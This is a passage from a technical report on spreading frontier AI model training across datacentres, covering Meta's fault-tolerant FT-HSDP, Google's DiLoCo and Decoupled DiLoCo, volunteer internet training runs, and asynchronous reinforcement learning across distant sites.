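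The zero gradient lets the replica catch up without repeating the steps it missed or delaying the other replicas. The replica later trains on its own unfinished data, so the run doesn't skip or repeat any batch.

NVIDIA's standard communication library couldn't easily add and remove replicas during a run, because it uses GPUs to control communication and they are poorly suited to managing these changes. Meta's engineers wrote a replacement in which CPUs manage the connections and GPUs move the data. In tests with 2 to 16 participants, the replacement's bandwidth was within 7% of the standard library's.

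Smaller replicas reduce the loss from each failure, but each GPU then needs more memory because every replica has to hold the whole model. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

### What Meta measured on 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues tested FT-HSDP in one short run on 98,304 H100s in four buildings. They divided the chips into 12 replicas of 8,192 and trained a model with several trillion parameters. Before any failure, each chip worked as fast as it did without FT-HSDP.

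The engineers then shut down one replica. The others stopped for about three minutes before continuing at full speed per GPU. Software that smooths the cluster's power draw caused about 45 seconds of this delay by reacting when all the GPUs stopped at once, and a software bug caused another 45 seconds. When the failed replica returned, it delayed the others by about 100 seconds, partly because its first step was slow.

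The measured stalls add up to more than four and a half minutes. The paper's three-minute total appears to depend on fixes for the power software and the bug working as expected, which Meta had not yet confirmed at full scale.

The paper calculates the 80% effective training time from that total. In each 18-minute cycle, all 12 replicas train for 8 minutes, 11 of them train for 7 minutes, and everything stops for 3 minutes:

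**(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%**

The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, which would give 68%, but 11/12 matches both its explanation and its result. With the stalls Meta measured, the same calculation gives 72%.

The benefit also depends on how often chips fail. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the usual number for H100s, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, a much lower rate than the 18-minute estimate implies. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes. Effective training time would be 80% with ordinary 10-minute restarts and 93% with FT-HSDP and its 3-minute stalls.

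### Effects on model quality

When one of 12 replicas drops out, each step uses a twelfth less data. This makes the gradient slightly noisier, which might make the model learn less well. Training progressed as expected in the test on 98,000 GPUs, but the test was too short to show whether the noise affects learning.

Salpekar and colleagues used 256 H100s to study how losing replicas affects model quality. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens, and started shutting down replicas after the first 200 billion. In the harshest test, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps.

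The models' prediction errors fluctuated after failures but returned to the level of an uninterrupted run. For the same amount of training data, the researchers found no clear difference in overall progress, including on separate tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text. They could reduce the fluctuations by scaling parameter updates by the square root of the share of replicas still working. With 11 of 12 replicas working, updates would be about 4% smaller.

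These results are encouraging, but Meta is extrapolating from 256 GPUs to a run almost 400 times as large. It acknowledges this weakness and points out that developers routinely use small experiments to choose training settings, because almost nobody can afford to repeat a full-size run.

### The same division of work as between distant sites

Another reason to keep each replica in one building is that the network delay between Meta's buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. Bandwidth is also scarcer over longer distances. If all the GPUs sent data between zones or buildings at full speed, they would need 2.8 times the available capacity.

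Meta therefore keeps the frequent exchanges of tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism inside each replica, and only the gradient exchange crosses between buildings. Distant sites need the same division for the same reason. A developer who has organised a campus this way has therefore already done part of the work of training across several sites.

FT-HSDP could also help when a whole site fails. If each site holds one or more complete replicas, a power cut or broken fibre route would remove only that site's replicas, and the other sites would keep training. But Meta tested the method only across nearby buildings, and losing a large site would remove much more computing power at once than losing one of 12 replicas.

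Catching up over a long distance looks feasible. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model described earlier needs about 14 bytes per parameter to store its parameters and optimiser records. At the same ratio, Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model would need about a petabyte. A 6 Pbps link could carry that in 1.3 seconds, well within the design's 4.8-second step, although the copy would compete with gradient traffic. A replica could also copy the data from another replica at the same site.

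### Reliability in training Muse Wonder

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta in October 2026, reports the *goodput* of a frontier training run for Muse Wonder, one of Meta's most capable models. Goodput usually means the share of allocated chip time spent on useful training steps. Muse Wonder's goodput was over 85% in pretraining and over 90% in reinforcement learning, where one rollout-generating machine can fail without stopping the others.

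The runs averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, which would be one interruption every 28 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Meta has since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, or 32 minutes, partly through firmware fixes. Both averages are well above the 30,000 GPU-hours used in the 18-minute estimate and close to the 51,000 for Llama 3.

With a failure every 28 minutes, 10-minute restarts would limit effective training time to about 65%. FT-HSDP with 3-minute stalls would allow 87%, close to Meta's pretraining figure of 85%. But a smaller run would fail less often, so a synchronous run on about 42,000 GPUs could also reach 85% with ordinary restarts. Meta's figure alone therefore isn't evidence that FT-HSDP works at 100,000 GPUs.

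Goodput and effective training time may also measure different things. Lee and colleagues note that a faulty machine can lower goodput by slowing a job without stopping it, whereas the 80% calculation includes only stalls and missing replicas. Whether engineers count idle spare machines as lost time can also make a large difference.

Quirk and colleagues, also at Meta, do count idle spares. They model a cluster of 73,728 GPUs and find that the best arrangement keeps 8 of the 72 GPUs in each rack as spares. The cluster then spends only 68.5% of its total GPU time on productive work, or about 78% excluding the idle spares. The model's goodput figure is higher, at 61,134 GPUs or 83% of the cluster, because its formula also includes speed gains from larger groups of connected chips and from giving the spares' power to working chips.

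### When failures come every minute

Meta plans to expand Prometheus, the cluster that trained Muse Wonder, to about a million GPUs that can work in lockstep. With one failure per 54,000 GPU-hours, a run on all of them would fail every 3.2 minutes. If each failure stopped every replica for three minutes, the run would make almost no progress.

Epoch AI's 10 GW design has 3.7 million chips, so at the same failure rate per chip it would have a failure about every 53 seconds, or every 11 training steps. If each replica had 8,192 chips and took 10 minutes to repair, about 11 of the roughly 450 replicas, or 2.5%, would be missing at any time. The shared stalls would matter far more. Keeping them to 5% of the run's time would mean stopping for less than three seconds per failure, but FT-HSDP waits 60 seconds just to detect one. A run of this size would need much faster detection or far more reliable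 machines.

Another approach is to add redundancy so that surviving chips can take over the work of failed ones. *SPARe* (2026) combines this with checkpoints and reports a 40–50% gain in training time in simulations of 600,000 H100s. It is unclear which approach works best because, according to *FailBench* (2026), no published study had compared such methods across different ways of dividing the work, on the same cluster and with the same failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a low-communication method also tested with simulated failures, lets groups of chips continue without waiting for one another at every step.

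## Can sites train well while communicating less?

Ordinary data parallelism keeps every copy of the model identical after every step, which is why Epoch AI's 10 GW design needs thousands of optical channels between sites. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy for many steps, and the sites periodically merge the copies after they have diverged. This needs far less bandwidth, but it also changes how the model learns and could make the model worse.

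### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. One round has five steps:

1. All M sites start with the same parameters, θ₀.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary *inner* optimiser.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from θ₀, and the sites average the differences:

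   **Δ = [(θ₀ − θ₁) + (θ₀ − θ₂) + … + (θ₀ − θₘ)] ÷ M**

4. A second, *outer* optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the starting parameters:

   **θ_new = OuterOpt(θ₀, Δ)**

5. Every site replaces its copy with θ_new and starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 10, and after each site trains alone for 30 steps, it is 9.6 at site A and 9.2 at site B. The differences are 0.4 and 0.8, so their average, Δ, is 0.6. The simplest outer optimiser would subtract Δ from 10 and get 9.4, the average of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the parameter, momentum lowers it further. Douillard's group found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

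The justification is experimental. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual theory of optimisers doesn't fully apply.

A DiLoCo round sends about as much data as one step of ordinary training, so average traffic falls by a factor of H, the number of training steps per round. The 2023 experiments used up to 500 steps per round with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

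### Sending the model in fragments

The original DiLoCo sends nothing for most of a round and then the whole model at once, so it needs a fast link that is idle most of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments and sending each at a different point in the round. With 24 fragments and a round of 24 steps, the sites exchange one twenty-fourth of the model at every step.

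The chips also keep calculating while the data travels. A site sends a fragment, carries on training, and puts the merged version into its model a step or two later. Delays this short have little effect on quality.

In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, each fragment would have 3 trillion parameters, or 48 terabits at 16 bits each. Each link in the ring would carry 46 terabits in a 4.8-second step, which takes 12 channels of 800 gigabits per second. The design has 7,500 channels. Part of that difference comes from overlapping communication with calculation, which ordinary training can also do. If ordinary training sent its gradients during the backward pass, it would need about 430 channels.

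Streaming DiLoCo still makes the sites advance together, so a slow or broken site holds up all the others.

### Learners that don't wait for one another

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that dependence. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the chips into *learners*, each with a full copy of the model. A central *synchroniser*, which runs on ordinary processors instead of accelerators, holds the shared version. The learners train continuously, while the following cycle runs in the background:

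1. **Report.** After every step, each learner sends the synchroniser a count of the steps and tokens it has processed since its last update.
2. **Quorum.** When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits for a minimum number of learners to report. Most of the experiments used eight learners and a minimum of one.
3. **Grace window.** If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits a little longer so that more learners can take part.
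4. **Merge.** The synchroniser collects the fragment from the learners that reported, combines their changes and applies the outer optimiser.
5. **Return.** It sends the merged fragment to all connected learners, which overwrite their own versions and continue.

The length of the grace window depends on the speed of the network. Google allowed two training steps for the whole process, or 10 seconds if each step takes 5. If reaching the quorum takes 2 seconds and the exchange itself takes 5, 3 seconds remain, and the synchroniser can spend part of that time waiting for slower learners.

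Learners that have done more work should count for more, so the synchroniser weights each one by

**tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)**

Suppose a healthy learner processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Its weight is the number of tokens times the tokens per step, both in millions, or 24 × 1 = 24. A learner that was offline for half that time processes 12 million tokens in 12 steps and gets 12 × 1 = 12. A third learner loses half its chips but keeps running. It processes 12 million tokens in 24 steps and gets 12 × 0.5 = 6, because each step used a smaller and noisier batch.

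Averaging also shrinks the combined change as the number of learners grows. The learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out, and the average of eight changes is only about a third as long as each one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on vision tests.

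A learner that misses a few steps catches up through the normal exchange of fragments. After a longer absence, it copies the parameters and optimiser records of a working learner, which keeps training during the transfer. In Meta's FT-HSDP, by contrast, the surviving replicas must stop and form a new ring because all replicas have to stay identical.

### Quality of the resulting models

Google compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on versions of its open Gemma 4 models. These were real training runs, with eight learners. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven vision tests.

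| Model | Training tokens | Text: ordinary / decoupled | Vision: ordinary / decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

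A larger mixture-of-experts model, which had 3.8 billion active parameters and saw 233 billion tokens in training, also performed about as well as its conventionally trained counterpart. It could have done worse, because each learner can balance the load among its experts only for its own data, not for the whole run.

The text scores differ by less than a point in either direction. On vision, Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower in all three shorter dense runs, by up to 2.1 points, but the gap disappeared when Google trained the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models for much longer. The longer runs are more relevant because frontier runs are long.

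Google also gave the 5-billion-parameter models the same further training after pretraining. The decoupled model then scored lower than the ordinary one on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Differences this large in opposite directions suggest that the tests are noisy for models of this size, and the results don't rule out a modest loss of knowledge.

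Not everyone has matched Google's results. In 2025, Acker and colleagues found that their own version of DiLoCo trained worse models than data parallelism did, a finding that Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge.

### Failures on a million simulated chips

Google used a simulator to estimate goodput (the share of chip time spent on useful steps) on clusters far larger than the roughly one thousand chips in its experiments. The main comparison is with *elastic* data parallelism, which removes the block of chips containing a failure, pauses to reorganise, and continues with the rest.

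| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Each learner behaves like a small independent cluster. When 1.2 million chips are split evenly among eight learners, each has 150,000, and their goodput is 88%, the same as a single elastic cluster of 150,000 chips.

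The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Meta's latest figure for Prometheus, 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, works out to one failure per chip every six years. At that rate, the 3.7 million chips in Epoch AI's design would fail about as often as 600,000 simulated ones. With 600,000 chips, the simulation has elastic data parallelism reaching 69% and eight learners reaching 94%, so eight learners still have a large advantage.

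The assumption about recovery, by contrast, favours a single large cluster. The simulated clusters reorganise in tens of seconds, whereas Meta's ordinary restarts take up to 10 minutes. Slower recovery would hurt every arrangement, but a single large cluster most, because all its chips would wait.

Google tested whether chip failures harm a model by training one with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens while following a simulated schedule of failures for 1.2 million chips. Whenever chips failed in the schedule, the real run used a smaller batch or lost a learner. The final scores were 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, almost the same as without failures.

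Independent learners would also help with the power problems described earlier. If a utility cut power to one campus for a few hours, the others could keep training. And because the learners don't pause at the same time, their swings in power demand would partly cancel out.

### Where the bandwidth saving comes from

Google's announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), gives the bandwidth that training needs as 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism and 0.84 Gbps for the new method, a 236-fold saving. Both figures are simulated. They are for a 5-billion-parameter model at eight datacentres, with one-second steps and chips that calculate 95% of the time. The technical paper's appendix also gives 3.3 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo without compression, which makes it possible to break the saving into three parts:

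- **Fewer bits (4 times).** The sites send each number in 4 bits instead of 16.
- **Fragments (24 times).** They exchange one twenty-fourth of the model per step.
- **More time for each transfer (about 2.5 times).** An ordinary gradient has to arrive within about 0.7 seconds, most of which is the backward pass. At 3.3 Gbps, a fragment takes nearly 1.8 seconds, almost the full two steps that the method allows.

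The last factor looks too generous. A new fragment leaves at every step and takes almost two steps to arrive, so two fragments usually share the link. The method would therefore need about 5.5 Gbps without compression (16 bits), a saving of about 35-fold, and 1.4 Gbps with compression (4 bits), a saving of about 140-fold. The compressed figure still supports the claim of a hundredfold reduction.

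Compressing communication to 4 bits seems to do little harm. In a 2-billion-parameter model trained through simulated failures, it raised prediction error by 0.09% and barely changed text scores, though the average vision score fell from 36.6 to 34.4. At 2 bits, the error rose by 32%, so this method leaves little room for further compression.

### Runs between distant sites

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. Douillard reports that the links between them carried only 2–5 Gbps, which existing connections between datacentres can provide. The model's full gradient takes up 192 gigabits at 16 bits per number, so sending it once at these speeds would take between 38 and 96 seconds. Sending a twenty-fourth of it would take 1.6 to 4 seconds, short enough to do while the learners keep calculating.

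The distant learners ran at about the same speed as learners in a single datacentre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower, according to Douillard. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run would arrange for more bandwidth in advance. The experiment is good evidence that the method works over slow links, but a developer with petabit links would gain far less from it. For this run, the paper reports only speed, not the quality of the finished model.

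Over slow links, bandwidth is a far greater obstacle than distance. Suppose two clusters 10,000 km apart trained a 30-billion-parameter model over a 25 Gbps link. A full exchange of 16-bit gradients would take about 19 seconds, while the distance would add only about 0.05 seconds each way. If the exchange were split into 24 fragments and sent as 4-bit numbers, as in Google's method, each fragment would take about 0.2 seconds to transfer.

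### More sites and larger models

The main doubt about DiLoCo is that quality falls as the number of model copies grows. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of seven sizes with one to eight copies and 30 steps between exchanges. The table shows how much higher or lower the prediction error was than with ordinary data parallelism.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
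|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Using more copies made the model worse at every size, but by steadily less as models grew. Charles and colleagues predicted from these results that DiLoCo with two copies would beat ordinary training for models above several billion parameters. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the prediction was correct.

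This reply is weaker than it first appears, because DiLoCo's outer optimiser improves training even with a single copy of the model, so a developer with one large site could get the same benefit. Compared with that single copy, training the 2.4-billion-parameter model as two copies raised the error by 0.3%, and training it as eight raised it by 1.5%. For the smallest model, using eight copies raised the error by 4%, so even on this fairer comparison the penalty shrinks as models grow.

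Making up for a small difference in error can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from the same data that a developer who goes from one copy to eight needs 1.5 times as much training compute to get an equally good model. If each further eightfold increase in copies multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, the 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, each training a separate copy, would need 1.8 times the compute. The 10 GW would then train a model only as good as 5.4 GW could train in one place. This is a crude extrapolation, and it ignores the improvement with model size, which could make the real penalty much smaller.

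There can be fewer copies than sites, however. Nearby sites with fast links could exchange gradients at every step and act as a single copy, with DiLoCo used between more distant groups. By the same rule, four such groups would need only 1.3 times the compute.

Google also found a limit in later experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo. A 2-billion-parameter model did about equally well with two, four or eight learners, but its vision score fell from 37.6 with eight to 33.6 with 16. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce this drop.

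### The cost of extra tuning

DiLoCo has settings that ordinary training doesn't, such as the number of steps between exchanges and the outer optimiser's learning rate, which controls how far it moves the parameters. Developers can't afford to test many combinations at full size. Charles and colleagues searched for the best settings on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters and found that they changed predictably with model size. They then used the predicted settings to train models of 4 and 10 billion parameters without a new search, and both runs succeeded.

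Researchers also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than ordinary training does, which lets a developer use more chips at once.

### Uneven hardware and data

A developer's sites may have different generations of chips. If each merge has to include all learners, the fast ones wait for the slow ones, but if none wait, most merges include only one learner. Google tested both extremes with eight learners on two generations of its TPU chips, adding delays to increase the differences in speed.

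| Rule for merging | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, plus a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The grace window recovered nearly all the lost quality without leaving any chips idle. But the slowest learners in this test were only 18% behind the fastest before Google added a further 10% variation.

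*HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) studied much greater differences in speed. Its five workers took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step, and each update changed the shared model as soon as it arrived. The fastest worker supplied 58% of the updates and the two slowest together supplied 12%. By the time an update from either of those two arrived, the shared model had typically changed 14 to 17 times. Such stale updates can push the model in a direction that no longer helps.

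Al Asif and colleagues compare each part of an incoming update with the shared model's recent direction of movement. They keep the parts that agree, turn the weakly related parts towards that direction, and weaken the parts that oppose it. In some groups of workers, they gave each worker data in a different language. When workers differed in both speed and data, the correction reduced the final error from 8.29 to 7.91. An existing method that corrects every part of the update in the same way reached 7.96, so most of the gain didn't depend on treating the parts separately.

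These tests used a very small model that had barely learned its task. For comparison, the largest model that Charles and colleagues tuned reached an error of 2.3, although on different data. The problem is real, but the results are weak evidence of how serious it would be in a frontier run. A company that owns all its sites can avoid most of it by giving each one a random sample of the same data. Uneven data is harder to avoid when the data can't leave a particular country or organisation.

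### The distance from frontier scale

The published quality comparisons used training runs that are tiny by frontier standards. Training Google's 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the 10-billion-parameter model that Charles and colleagues trained took less than half of that. GPT-6 Astra used about 30,000 times as much compute as the 5-billion-parameter run. In the experiments, the penalty for extra copies and the best settings both follow smooth trends, but a developer would have to extrapolate those trends far beyond any published test.

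A developer could gather much better evidence by doing two training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, one ordinary and one with DiLoCo. Each run would use about 1% of the compute for GPT-6 Astra, and the pair would narrow the gap by a factor of more than 300. Developers may have done such tests without publishing them. Until the results are public, the case for low-communication training is strongest with two to eight learners, each a large site or a group of nearby ones.

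### Training over the public internet

Some companies use similar methods to pool chips that belong to many owners, which is harder than linking a few campuses. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second, a small fraction of the bandwidth available to Google's 12-billion-parameter run. The machines vary widely, their owners can switch them off at any moment, and the organisers can't assume that every participant is honest. A frontier model also wouldn't fit on a typical participant's computer, so it has to be split across machines.

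Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe one of these runs in *Agora*. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs. The 330 contributing machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Unlike DiLoCo, the system splits the model's layers among machines. It compresses the data passed between them about a hundredfold, and machines with the same layers occasionally average a small share of their parameters. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster, and the model was nearly as good as one trained centrally.

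The run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/36,000 as much as GPT-6 Astra. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs, but that their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for conventional runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

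Epoch AI doubts that networks training over the internet could attract enough chips to train frontier models. It compares today's networks with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, and with the computers that maintain Bitcoin. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4. One with as much equipment as Bitcoin, worth about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons suggest that internet training networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times.

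The ceiling matters for regulation because many proposals for monitoring AI are based on the assumption that frontier training needs large, visible datacentres. That assumption mostly holds for a run across several company-owned campuses, since each campus is still easy to find. Epoch AI expects the largest developers to keep using their own sites, which are more efficient than a network of volunteers' machines.

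## Which parts of building a model are easiest to spread across sites?

DiLoCo reduces how often sites must combine their training updates. Much of the computing used to build a modern model needs no such exchange, because the chips only run a model and don't train it. Developers generate rollouts for reinforcement learning this way, as well as synthetic data, which is text that one model produces for training another.

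In reinforcement learning, a training cluster sends its latest model to the rollout sites. Each site generates and scores rollouts, then returns both for the next training step. The rollout sites don't need to communicate with each other. They also need less memory than the training cluster because they don't store gradients or optimiser states. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB, which would fit on 25 H100s before allowing for working memory, so even a small site can generate rollouts.

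### Traffic for a model with 2 trillion parameters

For the table, suppose that a 400 Gbps link connects two sites, that a pretraining step takes 5 seconds, and that a reinforcement-learning step takes 20 minutes and uses a billion tokens of rollouts, at 4 bytes per token.

| Work | Data to send | How often | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: gradients at 16 bits | 32 terabits each way | Every 5 seconds | 80 seconds |
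| Reinforcement learning: new model at 8 bits | 16 terabits | Every 20 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts and scores | 0.03 terabits | Every 20 minutes | 0.08 seconds |
| Synthetic data: model at 8 bits | 16 terabits | Once | 40 seconds |
| Synthetic data: a trillion tokens of text | 32 terabits | Once, over days or weeks | 80 seconds |

Reinforcement learning would keep the link between sites busy about 3% of the time. Data-parallel pretraining would leave the chips idle more than 90% of the time, because each exchange of data between sites takes 16 times as long as the training step. To finish each exchange within the time of one step, the sites would need a link of at least 6.4 terabits per second, about 480 times the average traffic of reinforcement learning.

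### Sending only the numbers that changed

A developer who rents chips around the world may have much slower links. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured transfers between two regions of Amazon's cloud, where each server's connection peaked at 5 Gbps. Sending a full copy of a 1-trillion-parameter model took 87.5 minutes.

Most of that transfer was unnecessary. In the first reinforcement-learning steps of six open models, only 0.6–1.2% of the stored parameters changed per step, because the 16-bit format rounds most small changes away. Near 0.02, for example, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart, while each update in these experiments moved a parameter by roughly 0.000001, so an update has about a 1 in 120 chance of changing the stored value. The training cluster typically keeps a more precise copy, in which small changes build up until they cross a rounding boundary.

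NeMo-DCR sends only the changes and updates a 1-trillion-parameter model in 150–300 seconds. For this test, Jiang and colleagues artificially changed 3–5% of the model's values, a larger share than they saw change in real training. Other groups found similar savings. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports sending up to 100 times less data, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a more than 100-fold reduction in a live test over the public internet, without making training worse.

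Finding the changes also takes time. With 32 training GPUs, sending the whole model was faster on links above about 200 Gbps, so the 400 Gbps link in the example wouldn't need this method. Sending only the changes also wouldn't help with ordinary pretraining, where sites exchange gradients and nearly every number is new at each step.

### Learning from a slightly outdated model

If the rollout sites waited for every new version of the model, they would sit idle during each training step and transfer. In *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, they keep generating rollouts with the version they have. The training cluster then learns from the work of an older model, and the lag is roughly

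**lag in steps = (transfer time + rollout time) ÷ training time per step**

If a transfer takes 40 seconds and rollouts and training take 20 minutes each, the lag is about one step, and almost none of it comes from the distance between sites. Jiang and colleagues cite a measurement for Kimi K2, a 1-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in which rollouts took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of each step. A 40-second transfer would add 0.3% to the rollout time.

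An older model makes some mistakes that the current one no longer makes, so some of the rollouts are less useful. They also bias the update, because the older model chooses words with different probabilities. Developers can correct for this by weighting each token by

**probability under the current model ÷ probability under the older model**

Suppose the older model chose a word 20% of the time and the current model would choose it 30% of the time. In 100 attempts, the older model produces the word 20 times on average. Each appearance gets a weight of 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, so the 20 appearances count as 30, the average number the current model would have produced.

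This correction can make training unstable. If a word's probability has risen from 0.1% to 10%, its weight is 100, and that one word could dominate the update. Developers therefore limit the lag and cap the weights, which improves stability but introduces some bias. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system that strictly limits the lag to one step. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes one that lets the developer choose the limit, and reports that models with 4 to 32 billion parameters trained over real long-distance links learned about as well as those trained with strong conventional methods.

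### INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a run in which volunteers around the world generated the rollouts. Their company, Prime Intellect, started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on mathematics and coding. Each round had four stages:

1. **Send.** The training cluster sent the new model to the volunteers through relay servers. The 62 GB transfer took 14 minutes on average, at about 0.6 Gbps.
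2. **Generate.** The volunteers' machines produced 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 tasks. A fixed formula assigned the tasks so that nobody could pick easy ones.
3. **Check.** Trusted machines verified a sample of the work, usually within a minute, to catch anyone who had used a different model. A company that owns all its sites can skip this stage.
4. **Train.** The cluster made eight updates, each from 512 attempts.

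The text sent back would have totalled about 0.5 GB, less than 1% of the model's size, even if every attempt had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as training on them, so more than 80% of the computing took place outside the training cluster. In the run with shorter answers, a batch of rollouts was ready 22 minutes after each transfer and training on it also took 22 minutes, so the training chips rarely waited. With longer answers, a batch was ready after 29 minutes and training took 21. Jaghouar and colleagues report almost no idle time in that run either, but judging by these times, the training chips sometimes waited for rollouts.

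The run used rollouts that were two steps old. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, lags of up to four steps didn't slow learning. The software didn't correct for the lag in either case, because it calculated its weights by comparing the current model with the one at the start of the training step, not with the older version that generated the rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues had to cap these weights at 4 for unsuccessful attempts, because the standard formula sets no upper limit there and large values had made training collapse.

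The finished model improved only slightly on QwQ-32B. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had. The main runs had no single-site equivalent for comparison, so they are stronger evidence that the logistics work than that distance doesn't affect quality.

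### A larger run in 2026

Cursor used the same approach to train Composer 2, a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 times as many as INTELLECT-2. Fireworks, which supplied the computing for the rollouts, says the reinforcement learning ran across three to four clusters worldwide. The rollout clusters were in the United States and Europe. After each training step, the training cluster uploaded the changes to the model to shared cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloaded them separately. The changes were only a few gigabytes, compared with about 2,000 GB for the whole model at 16 bits. Training continued even when part or all of the rollout service went down.

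Cursor's Composer 2 matched some leading models on coding tests, so spreading part of a model's training across sites is no longer only a research technique. The run did not test pretraining across sites, because Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had already trained.

### How developers divide their computing

Estimates of how developers divide their computing come mostly from financial documents and press reports.

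| Developer | Period | Estimated division |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Final training runs took 9.6% of about $5 billion in research computing |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half for research and training, half for serving users |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) for research and training, $2.7 billion (40%) for serving users |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | Final training runs took 22.6% of $141 million in research computing |
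| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | Final training runs took 12.3% of $216 million in research computing |

Denain and Wu made the estimates for final runs, which include both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's, for example, falls to about 12% without its video models. The shares also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Epoch AI based the Anthropic figures on projections that The Information reported in late 2025, and worked out the cost of serving users from the expected profit margin.

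None of these estimates separates pretraining from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would take more chip time for the same amount of arithmetic, because it involves generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% utilisation and reinforcement learning no more than 20%. If pretraining achieved 30% and reinforcement learning 10%, reinforcement learning would take three times as many chip-hours for the same arithmetic.

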